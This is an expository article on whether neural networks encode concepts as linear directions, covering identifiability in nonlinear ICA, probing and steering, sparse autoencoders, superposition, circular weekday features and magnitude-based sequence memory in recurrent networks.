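# Linear and nonlinear concept structure in embedding spaces, and what nonlinear independent component analysis can recover

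## Embeddings, concepts and what it means to recover a factor

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is an *activation*. When researchers treat this vector as the network's representation of the input, they call it an *embedding*, and the space of all such vectors is the *embedding space*. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network has learned, often by looking in this space for patterns that correspond to concepts, such as the past tense or the colour red. A popular working assumption is that each concept corresponds to a direction.

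Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older idea from statistics and signal processing. It assumes that the data is a mixture of a few hidden variables, called *factors*, and tries to recover them. In linear ICA the mixing is multiplication by a matrix, while in nonlinear ICA it can be almost any smooth, invertible function. ICA is useful to interpretability researchers because a theory of when factors can be recovered from a mixture might also establish when concepts can be found in embeddings without labelling them first.

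### From factors to embeddings

A simple example is a program that draws a ball on a grey background from two numbers, the ball's horizontal position *p* and its colour *c* on a scale from blue to red. These numbers are the factors. The output is a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. The function *g* that maps factors to pictures is called the *mixing function*, and even in this example it is far from linear. Averaging a picture of a ball at the left edge with one of a ball at the right edge gives two faint balls, whereas if *g* were linear it would give one ball in the middle.

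A network *f* then maps the picture to an embedding of, say, 512 numbers. The composition *h = f∘g* maps (*p*, *c*) directly to the embedding. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) use *h* in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, and stress that it is a tool for analysis, since training the network doesn't require knowing *g* or the factors. They also built a benchmark called 3DIdent, a harder version of the ball program that renders a three-dimensional object with shadows and changing light and records the true factors.

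As *p* and *c* vary, the embeddings form a two-dimensional sheet in the 512-dimensional space. If *h* is linear (up to a constant offset), the sheet is flat, and moving the ball a given distance to the right adds the same vector to the embedding, whatever the ball's position and colour. If *h* is nonlinear, the sheet can bend, and the direction that corresponds to moving right may vary with the ball's position and colour.

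Two questions about *h* recur throughout the subject. Is it linear, and can *p* and *c* be recovered from the embeddings alone? Neither property implies the other. A network trained to recognise shapes might map red and blue balls to the same embedding, which loses colour however flat the sheet is, while a strongly curved *h* may lose no information. Even if *h* has an inverse, someone who does not know *h* still has to estimate that inverse. With a few thousand embeddings labelled with *p* and *c*, this is ordinary regression. Without labels, it requires some assumption about the factors or the mixing.

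*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same setup to text, with *g* mapping concepts to text and *f* mapping text to a language model's embedding of the last token. There is no drawing program for text, so *g* is a postulate here, and a fairly bold one. The *linear representation hypothesis* claims that networks encode concepts as directions that add together. In this setup, it means that *f∘g* is linear, so the embedding equals one fixed matrix times the vector of concept values. Joshi and colleagues expect far more concepts than embedding dimensions, in which case the matrix has no inverse even if the hypothesis is exactly true.

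A factor is a hidden variable assumed to have generated the data, whereas a concept is a property that people can name and that a network may represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses *concept* more broadly, for any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not it has a human description. Concepts and factors do not always match. In an example from *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), an engineer can measure a resistor's temperature, resistance, current and voltage. But resistance depends on temperature, and Ohm's law fixes voltage once current and resistance are known, so only two of the four quantities vary freely. A method that returned only temperature and current would lose no information, and one that returned all four would also be right, at another level of description.

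Researchers can apply ICA to this chain of maps by training *f* itself to undo *g*, with the raw pictures as the observed mixture. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how the factors vary, a network trained by contrastive learning inverts *g* up to a linear map. Contrastive learning pulls the embeddings of related inputs together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Researchers can also leave a trained network as it is and apply ICA to its activations, in which case the embeddings are the observed mixture and *h* is the mixing function. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast between learning a representation from scratch and interpreting a large network that is already trained. People who study language models nearly always work with trained networks, and one advantage is that linear ICA may be enough if *h*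 is linear, no matter how nonlinear *g* is.

### Identifiability and its degrees

Suppose a method fits the pictures perfectly and returns two hidden variables. Are they position and colour? That depends on whether the model is *identifiable*. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define the term for a family of probability models P_θ, where θ stands for everything unknown (for the ball, the mixing function and the distribution of the factors). The family is identifiable if

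P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for all x ⟹ θ₁ = θ₂.

A model is identifiable if any two parameter settings that produce the same distribution of data must be the same setting. For example, if a biased coin is tossed repeatedly, the share of heads converges on the probability of heads, so a model with that probability as its only parameter is identifiable. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" whenever the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. More tosses or a better estimation method cannot distinguish these settings, because the model itself is not identifiable.

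Hidden variables can't be recovered exactly, because the pictures don't show whether the program measured position in centimetres or inches, or which factor it listed first. Theorists therefore settle for identifiability *up to an equivalence class*. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) replaces θ₁ = θ₂ with θ₁ ~ θ₂, where ~ means equal apart from the differences one has agreed to ignore. For a network trained to undo *g*, the question is then which class of functions *h* must belong to. The usefulness of a recovery theorem depends largely on how small that class is.

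| What stays unknown | A possible output for the factors (*p*, *c*) | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary invertible nonlinear map | (*u*, *c* + *u*²), where *u* = *p* + *c*² | All the information, in no usable arrangement |
| An invertible linear map (*linear identifiability*) | (2*p* + *c*, *p* + 2*c*) | A flat sheet, with the factors still mixed |
| Order, and a one-variable transformation of each factor (*component-wise identifiability*) | (*c*³, tanh *p*) | Separate factors on warped scales |
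| Order and scale | (−3*c*, 2*p*) | Separate factors, up to sign and unit of measurement |

In the middle of the ranking, linear and component-wise identifiability have no strict order, because neither class of transformations contains the other. Linear maps keep straight lines straight but can mix the factors, while one-variable transformations keep the factors separate but can stretch their scales unevenly. Component-wise identifiability ranks higher because most people who look for concepts want them one at a time.

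Linear ICA reaches the bottom row of the table when its assumptions hold. Nonlinear ICA can at best reach the row above it because, as Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, the mixing function can compensate for a monotonic rescaling of a single factor, so no data can reveal the rescaling. Independence of the factors alone is not enough to move nonlinear ICA beyond the top row.

Several of the best-known theorems establish only the level of recovery in the linear row. An example of an output in that row is *a* = 2*p* + *c* and *b* = *p* + 2*c*, where *p* is the ball's position and *c* is its colour. A ball at position 0.2 with colour 0.6 and a ball at position 0.4 with colour 0.2 both have *a* = 1.0, so *a* alone determines neither position nor colour. Changing *a* alone also changes both factors. If *a* rises by 0.3 while *b* stays fixed, *p* rises by 0.2 and *c* falls by 0.1, so the ball moves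 to the right and turns bluer.

Both factors can be computed exactly from *a* and *b*, since *p* = (2*a* − *b*)/3 and *c* = (2*b* − *a*)/3. But deriving these formulas requires knowing the matrix, which someone with only *a* and *b* does not. Another model could treat *a* and *b* as the true factors, undo the matrix internally and then draw the ball, and it would generate exactly the same pictures. Only an assumption about the factors can exclude that model. Assuming independence does so, because *a* and *b* are correlated when *p* and *c* are independent with equal variance. If *p* and *c* are also Gaussian, however, every rotation of them is independent too, so the assumption cannot exclude models that use rotated factors. Khemakhem and colleagues call it "very desirable" to remove the linear ambiguity.

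### Reading, changing and scoring concepts

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, trained to read a concept from activations. For the ball, one would collect embeddings with known positions and fit a weighted sum of the 512 numbers to predict *p*. This works even if the embedding mixes *p* linearly with other factors, because the labels supply what ICA would have to infer. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that perturbing some components of a language model's activations changed the probe's readout but not the model's behaviour.

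*Steering* directly tests how a network uses its activations. Researchers change an activation during a forward pass, typically by adding a vector at some layer, then let the remaining layers run on the result with the network's weights fixed. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes a common choice of vector, the difference between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of examples. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, because the result depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows.

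A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a longer vector *s* whose entries are mostly zero, and a linear decoder *D* turns *s* back into an approximation of *x*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *Ds*‖² + λ‖*s*‖₁

averaged over a large collection of activations. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the absolute values of the entries of *s*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. Each column of *D* is a direction in the embedding space, so the SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues note that the columns usually have to have length one. Otherwise training could shrink every entry of *s* and lengthen the columns to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser. None of this ensures that one entry of *s* matches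 one concept: Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, SAEs come with no guarantee of identifiability.

Scoring a recovery requires data whose true factors are known. The usual measure is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each true factor with a different recovered coordinate so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible, then averages the absolute correlations of the pairs. A perfect score is 1. Mueller and colleagues use a looser version that picks the best coordinate for each concept separately, so the same coordinate can be matched to more than one concept.

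A code can have a high MCC even if none of its coordinates isolates a factor. For the mixed output (2*p* + *c*, *p* + 2*c*), with *p* and *c* independent and equally variable, each matched correlation is 2/√5, so the MCC is about 0.89. If *p* and *c* are themselves correlated at 0.9, the same code scores 0.99. *Who Guards the Guardians?* proves more generally that the MCC of a linearly mixed code approaches 1 as the factors become more correlated. It also reports an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when the code had half as many coordinates as samples. Language model studies are at risk of similarly inflated scores, because a model with 4,096-dimensional activations tested on a few hundred examples has many more coordinates than samples.

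The score can also be too low. Suppose a network encodes an angle as its sine and cosine. Together they determine the angle, but neither correlates perfectly with it, and such codes scored only about 0.85 in the same paper's tests. The MCC is therefore a poor measure of recovery for any concept that a network spreads over several coordinates.

Work on linear identifiability often uses R² instead, the share of the variance in the true factors that a regression on the recovered code can explain. The mixed ball code has an R² of exactly 1. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) describes R² as a measure of predictability, not identifiability, which is fair, but R² is useful alongside an MCC. If the code contains all the factors but still mixes them, we would expect a linear R² near 1 and a clearly lower MCC.

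## The claim that concepts are linear directions, and the evidence for it

Most papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis use the term for something looser than a linear *f∘g*, and their definitions vary. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers containing the phrase by December 2025, up from 16 at the end of 2023. Much of the work it reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify a linear method and never tests it.

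The name "linear representation hypothesis" refers to at least five different claims. In the table, *x* is an activation, *w*, *v* and *a*ᵢ are vectors of the same length as *x*, and *z*₁, *z*₂, … are the values of the concepts.

| Version | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Reading | A linear probe, *w*·*x* plus a constant, gives the concept's value |
| Steering | Adding *v* to *x* changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone |
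| One dimension | Changing only this concept always moves *x* along the same direction |
| Additivity | *x* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + …, up to a constant, with one fixed vector per concept |
| Strong version | The network encodes every concept it uses as a direction |

### How the claims come apart

A probe need not point in the direction it detects. Suppose a two-dimensional activation stores how much a text is about cats along the direction (1, 0) and how happy it is along (1, 1). A text with cat value *z*₁ and happiness *z*₂ then has the activation (*z*₁ + *z*₂, *z*₂). The probe (1, −1) reads the cat value exactly, because it subtracts the second number from the first. Adding the cat direction (1, 0) to the activation raises the cat value by 1 and leaves happiness unchanged, but adding the probe's vector (1, −1) raises the cat value by 2 and lowers happiness by 1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng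 (2026) use the same two concepts to show this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general reason. If every activation is rewritten in new coordinates, *x*′ = *Ax*, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, but a probe *w* must become (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* to keep its readings the same. Both are lists of, say, 4,096 numbers, so it is easy to use one as the other. Converting between them properly requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and neither claim supplies one.

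Additivity also does not guarantee that a linear probe can read each concept. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most one is present in any text. Anyone who knows the directions can decode the activation (2, 2), since only the third concept at strength 2 produces it. A linear probe for the third concept cannot detect that concept, because the probe must return 0 for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which forces it to return 0 for (1, 1) as well.

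A linear probe can also read a concept that doesn't fit on one line. If a network places red, green and blue at the corners of a triangle, a linear probe can separate each colour from the other two, but the colours take up two dimensions. Yao and colleagues point out that this is still compatible with linearity, because a plane is a linear subspace. A concept that a probe can read may also be impossible to steer. If the next layer multiplies a coordinate by zero, a probe can still read that coordinate, but changing it has no effect.

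### Word pairs as directions

The idea became popular through word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues observed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests a single direction for gender. The standard test is to find the missing word in "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to …" by computing the vector *b* − *a* + *c* and choosing the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with it. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one, BATS. The pattern evidently held for some relations but not for many others.

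Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the word-pair idea into a theory of the last layer of a language model. At that layer the model has an activation *x* for the text so far and an output vector *γ* for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of each next word is proportional to exp(*x*·*γ*). Suppose that the differences *γ*(queen) − *γ*(king), *γ*(woman) − *γ*(man) and so on are all positive multiples of one vector *γ*_W. Then

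log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *x*·(*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)) = *α* *x*·*γ*_W

for some positive number *α*. The vector *γ*_W therefore works as a linear probe for whether the model is about to use the female word. The matching steering vector is a different one, *λ*_W. It has a positive product with *γ*_W and a product of zero with the corresponding vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as the choice between English and French. Adding it to *x* raises the odds of "queen" against "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged.

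Training does not determine the angles between such vectors. Multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix, and all the activations by its inverse transpose, leaves every output probability unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, which they call the *causal inner product*, that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. With this inner product, the probe and the steering vector for a concept coincide. In practice they estimate it from the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which gives *λ*_W = Cov(*γ*)⁻¹*γ*_W. The estimate assumes that independent concepts are uncorrelated across randomly drawn words. A family of inner products still qualifies under this assumption, and they chose the simplest.

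Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the difference between the two words of a pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the male-to-female direction did not. When they added increasing amounts of the gender vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

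This is good evidence that linear directions can be used to read and steer concepts at the last layer, if a pair of single words can express the concept. The formula for the word probabilities applies only to that layer, and Lee and colleagues object to papers that cite the theory to support claims about earlier layers.

### Captions as sums of ideal words

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) tested additivity in CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space. The test used captions for every combination of attributes such as a colour and an object. The mean of all the caption embeddings is *u*₀, and the "ideal word" for a colour or object is the mean embedding of the captions that contain it, minus *u*₀. The sum *u*₀ + *u*(green) + *u*(house) approximates the embedding of the caption for a green house, and no other additive approximation has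 a smaller total squared error across the whole set.

To classify a photo, CLIP compares its embedding with those of candidate captions. On the MIT-States benchmark, which has 28,175 possible attribute-object pairs, CLIP chose the right pair for 7.7% of photos when given a caption for each pair. Replacing the caption embeddings with sums of only 360 ideal words raised this to 11.5%. On a second benchmark, UT Zappos, the ideal words did slightly worse than full captions (10.8% against 12.4%). The sums therefore lose little information that CLIP's classifier could use, though this is an easy test to pass because the classifier's accuracy is so low even with full captions.

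Trager and colleagues also proved that caption embeddings are exactly additive if and only if the model treats the parts of the caption as independent given any image. This follows because CLIP's probabilities are exponentials of inner products, so adding vectors corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Language often breaks this condition. In "a green house", for example, "house" affects the meaning of "green". When the team fed the sum of ideal words to an image generator, it drew houses that were green in colour, consistent with the average meaning of "green" across objects. The sum was useful there because the phrase's actual embedding was not additive.

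### Probing and steering inside language models

Whether a concept looks linear inside a network can depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and others on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear code. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead tested whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model therefore had a linear code for the board, defined relative to the player about to move.

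The same survey lists concepts for which linear probes or steering worked, including sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, political perspective and refusal. It also lists failures. Merullo and colleagues found that the map from a subject to a related object tends to be linear when the two often appear together in the training text (e.g. countries and their capitals), but not when they rarely do (e.g. companies and their chief executives). Both probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, which is awkward for the theory because the existing theorems on why linearity arises are about the last layer.

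*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions ranging from a discriminant that takes the spread of the data into account to the difference of means commonly used for steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for reading the concept differed from the best direction for steering, which was consistently closer to the difference of means. We would expect this from the cat and happiness example, since a good probe tilts away from other concepts to avoid picking them up.

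Another reason for the gap is that later layers respond to some directions much more than to others. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effect on later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. Ordinary probes had evidently put much of their weight on directions that later layers barely used.

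*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) covers 24 families of concepts and finds that steering works better for concepts that are linearly accessible through the model's own output layer. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, five families of factual concepts were present but had a linear accessibility of zero, and steering them had no effect. These failures are evidence only against steering with one added vector at that layer, not against the linear hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether steering fails because the method assumes a simpler geometry than the model has.

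### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe that works on new examples shows that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts the label for that kind of data, in one model and at one layer. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming a representation is linear should specify the model, layer, concept, data and acceptable error. They also distinguish between whether a model forms a representation, which probes can test, and whether the model uses it, which requires an intervention to test.

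Even the claim about formation needs controls, because a probe can score well by memorising which words belong to which class. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task that assigns random labels to words. If the probe learns those just as well, its success on the real labels means little. A probe can also rely on a correlated concept. In an example from Park and colleagues, if the French text is mostly about men, a probe for gender could learn to detect French instead.

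A model may not use information that its activations contain. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked language models whether one thing causes another, then repeated the question with cause and effect swapped. A linear probe on the activations could identify the direction of causation in cases where the models' yes-or-no answers failed to express it. The probe would therefore have been a poor guide to the models' answers.

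Nor does a good probe establish that the concept occupies one dimension, or that the activation is a sum of concepts.

### Superposition

In *superposition*, a network stores more concepts than its space has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If the directions it adds together had to be exactly perpendicular, it could store only one concept per dimension, since a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions.

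The number of such directions grows exponentially with *d*. The cosine of the angle between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The chance that its absolute value exceeds some small *ε* is at most 2exp(−*dε*²/2). *N* random directions form about *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed *ε* is less than one as long as *N* is below exp(*dε*²/4). For *ε* = 0.1, which keeps every angle within six degrees of a right angle, this guarantees that at least about 28,000 such directions exist in 4,096 dimensions. In 8,192 dimensions the figure is about 780 million, because doubling *d* squares the bound.

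Superposition causes interference. If *k* concepts are active at once, a probe for one also picks up a little of each of the others, up to about *ε* each, so the errors can total about *kε* in the worst case. To keep the total small, *ε* has to shrink in proportion to 1/*k*, so the number of dimensions has to grow like *k*² log *m*, where *m* is the total number of concepts. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes cannot do much better than this, however the directions are arranged. A nonlinear decoder needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. Superposition therefore works well when each text involves few concepts, and far fewer can be active at once if the network has to read them linearly.

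It is harder to establish whether language models do this. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as direct evidence, because they find many more interpretable directions than there are dimensions. But the people who train an SAE choose the size of its dictionary. In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Smith (2024) gives the example of a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with a large enough dictionary could instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, and counting them would overstate how many the model stores.

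### Random directions as a control

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that we learn little about two concepts by finding that they are perpendicular if nearly all directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. They raised this objection to both the work of Park and colleagues and a later paper from the same group, which reported that hierarchies have a characteristic geometry, in which the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

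Golechha and colleagues ran the published code on made-up categories of unrelated objects and found the same geometry. They also found it when they replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones. The causal inner product partly explains this, because rescaling by the covariance matrix makes all the word vectors closer to perpendicular. For example, any three words with mutually perpendicular vectors of length one can form a category whose vector *m* is their average. For each member *a*, both *a*·*m* and *m*·*m* equal 1/3, so *m* is perpendicular to *a* − *m* no matter what the words mean.

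Park replied publicly, conceding that the original experiments lacked baselines and reporting new experiments that included them. Shuffling the vectors among the words preserved the perpendicularity only when the parent category and its subcategory shared words in the data used to estimate them. When Park estimated the two from separately drawn samples, the perpendicularity disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This supports a version of the hierarchy result. The objection also doesn't affect the finding that word pairs align, because Park and colleagues had compared those pairs with random ones from the start. Without such a control, however, perpendicularity is very weak evidence.

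### The strong version

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that networks encode some concepts as directions but doubts that they encode all of them this way. More examples of linear concepts don't settle whether all concepts are linear, because researchers find these examples with methods that look for directions.

The main argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program represents the rule for knight moves explicitly if it looks up a stored rule, and tacitly if its circuits together produce only legal knight moves without the rule being stored anywhere. AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through future positions, may prefer one move to another because of the combined result of a long search. Smith grants that the preference must show up somewhere, but the reasons for it need not correspond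 to any direction in any layer.

One could object that a language model has no such search procedure attached, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal one in its weights. The chess case shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it doesn't show how much of it language models have. Still, the possibility undermines one proposed use of interpretability, which is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. A model could pursue a goal through many separate habits, as bacteria pursue reproduction, without having a direction that represents the goal, so the list would not include it.

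A single clear counterexample would refute the strong version, and Lee and colleagues cite several. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and some small recurrent networks store a token's position in a vector's magnitude, not its direction. These cases do not refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that they did not mean to include concepts such as the days of the week.

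## Concepts stored as circles, curves and magnitudes

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal angles on a circle of radius one, so that day *k* (Monday is 0, Sunday is 6) has the coordinates (cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)). No single steering vector can advance every day by one. If a vector *v* did, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7*v*, and therefore *v*, would have to be zero. The steps between neighbouring days all have the same length, about 0.87, but each points in a different direction. A rotation by a seventh of a turn does advance every day by one.

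Straight lines between days also leave the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the midpoint of two days *m* steps apart lies cos(π*m*/7) from the centre, which is about 0.90 for neighbouring days and 0.22 for days three steps apart. Steering halfway from Monday to Thursday therefore leads close to the centre, between 0.8 and 1.2 away from each of the seven days, rather than to the part of the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday. The later layers may never have received an activation like that in training.

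A linear probe would not reveal any of this, because it can separate each day from the other six just as it could separate the colours at the corners of a triangle.

### Features that don't split into single directions

A concept that takes up two dimensions might still be two one-dimensional concepts side by side. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give a definition that rules this out. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, *a* and *b*, in one of two ways:

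- The feature is *separable* if the parts are statistically independent, *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The feature is a *mixture* if *b* is zero for some of the inputs, and these don't overlap with the rest. An example is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Any Gaussian cloud of points is reducible, because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent.

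Real activations are noisy and never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* over all rotations, and it is zero if the feature is separable. The *ε-mixture index* is

*M*_ε(*f*) = max over *v*, *c* of P( |*v*·*f* + *c*| < ε √E[(*v*·*f* + *c*)²] ),

the largest share of the points that fits into one thin, flat band. With ε = 0.1, seven exact points on a circle have an index of 2/7, since a line can pass through only two of them. If each day had its own axis instead, the index would be 6/7, because six of the seven days have a zero on any given axis. An irreducible feature should combine a high separability index with a low mixture index.

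Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find such features without knowing them in advance. Two perpendicular directions can describe a circle, but both would be active most of the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE therefore tends to learn many similar directions that each cover a short arc. The researchers grouped the dictionary directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the results on both indices. Of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30, and each showed its values in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The researchers found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

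### Weekday arithmetic

The same team used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 despite having both circles, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, the researchers trained a probe that maps the activation at the word "Monday" to Monday's point on a circle. They then replaced that point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation at that word. The point's two coordinates were therefore nearly enough to specify the day in the question. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle,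 and the answer depended on the angle.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only then converts 14 to February. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but a probe could not reliably find a circle of months at that token until layers 22–25. When the researchers transplanted part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". A transplant in the other direction tended to make it answer 14, or sometimes 114.

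This is compatible with the result of Engels and colleagues, which concerned how the model stores the day or month in the question. It shows that a circle can affect the output even if the model doesn't calculate with it. The model does the addition using other circles, which represent a number by its position in cycles of 2, 5 or 10, regardless of the length of the week or year.

### When a curve still counts as linear

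Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah, who had helped to popularise the linear representation hypothesis, replied in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the usual definition of the hypothesis conflates two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and argued that only the second matters much. The second claim requires that the vectors of two features add up when both are present, and that a feature's vector gets longer without changing direction when the feature is present more strongly.

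A circle can have both properties, but it needs its own plane, roughly perpendicular to the directions of other concepts. Within that plane, the angle must encode the day, and the distance from the centre must encode how strongly the concept of a weekday is present. GPT-2's circles fit this description quite well, because their radius grew along a further "intensity" dimension, making the overall shape a cone. Each point on the circle then defines a ray with a fixed meaning, so a linear probe for one day still works. Olah expects most interpretability methods to need little change for such features, but says it would be "back to the drawing board" if activations did not add and scale in this way.

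Engels and colleagues accept the distinction and added the word "One-Dimensionally" to their title to reflect it. We think Olah is right about the mathematics, but the distinction matters in practice. Much of the work on language models relies on steering with one fixed vector per concept, which fails for a circle even if the circle is linear in Olah's sense. Whether the map *h* from factors to embeddings is linear also depends on what we count as the factor. The embedding is a nonlinear function of the weekday's angle but a linear function of the angle's sine and cosine. This choice of factor matters again for theorems on linear recovery.

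The circle could still be just seven separate directions that happen to lie in one plane. Olah suggests checking values in between, such as midnight on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues tested the phrases "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and their equivalents for the other days. In Mistral, the early version lay closer to the previous day on the circle and the late version closer to the next. This is decent evidence that the model represents time as continuous, at least for simple phrases.

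### Position stored as magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a representation that does not fit even the broader definition. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and keep a single vector as their memory, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The memory vector had between 48 and 1,024 entries, a number called the hidden size. Even the smallest networks repeated at least 95% of the sequences perfectly.

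The obvious linear solution is to reserve a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. The researchers searched for such subspaces, swapped their contents between two sequences and checked whether the network then produced exactly the expected sequence. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. In the smallest networks, both interventions almost always failed.

These networks instead put all the positions into the same space at different scales. For the sequence a, b, c, the memory might be

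*m* = *e*_a + 0.1 *e*_b + 0.01 *e*_c,

where *e*_a is the vector for token a, whatever its position. The token with the largest scale dominates, so the network outputs a. It then receives its own output as the next input and subtracts *e*_a, which leaves b as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to get to the next.

The number 3.52 stores the digits 3, 5 and 2 in a similar way. No linear function of the number returns its second digit, because it would have to give 3.52 and 4.52 the same value, and the only linear functions that do so are constant.

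To replace token A with token B at position *j*, the researchers added *s*ⱼ(*e*_B − *e*_A) to the memory, where the scale *s*ⱼ depends on the position. They learned the token vectors and the rule for the scales from data. The table gives the share of interventions that produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Hidden size | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair of tokens | Magnitude-based |
|---|---|---|---|
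| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

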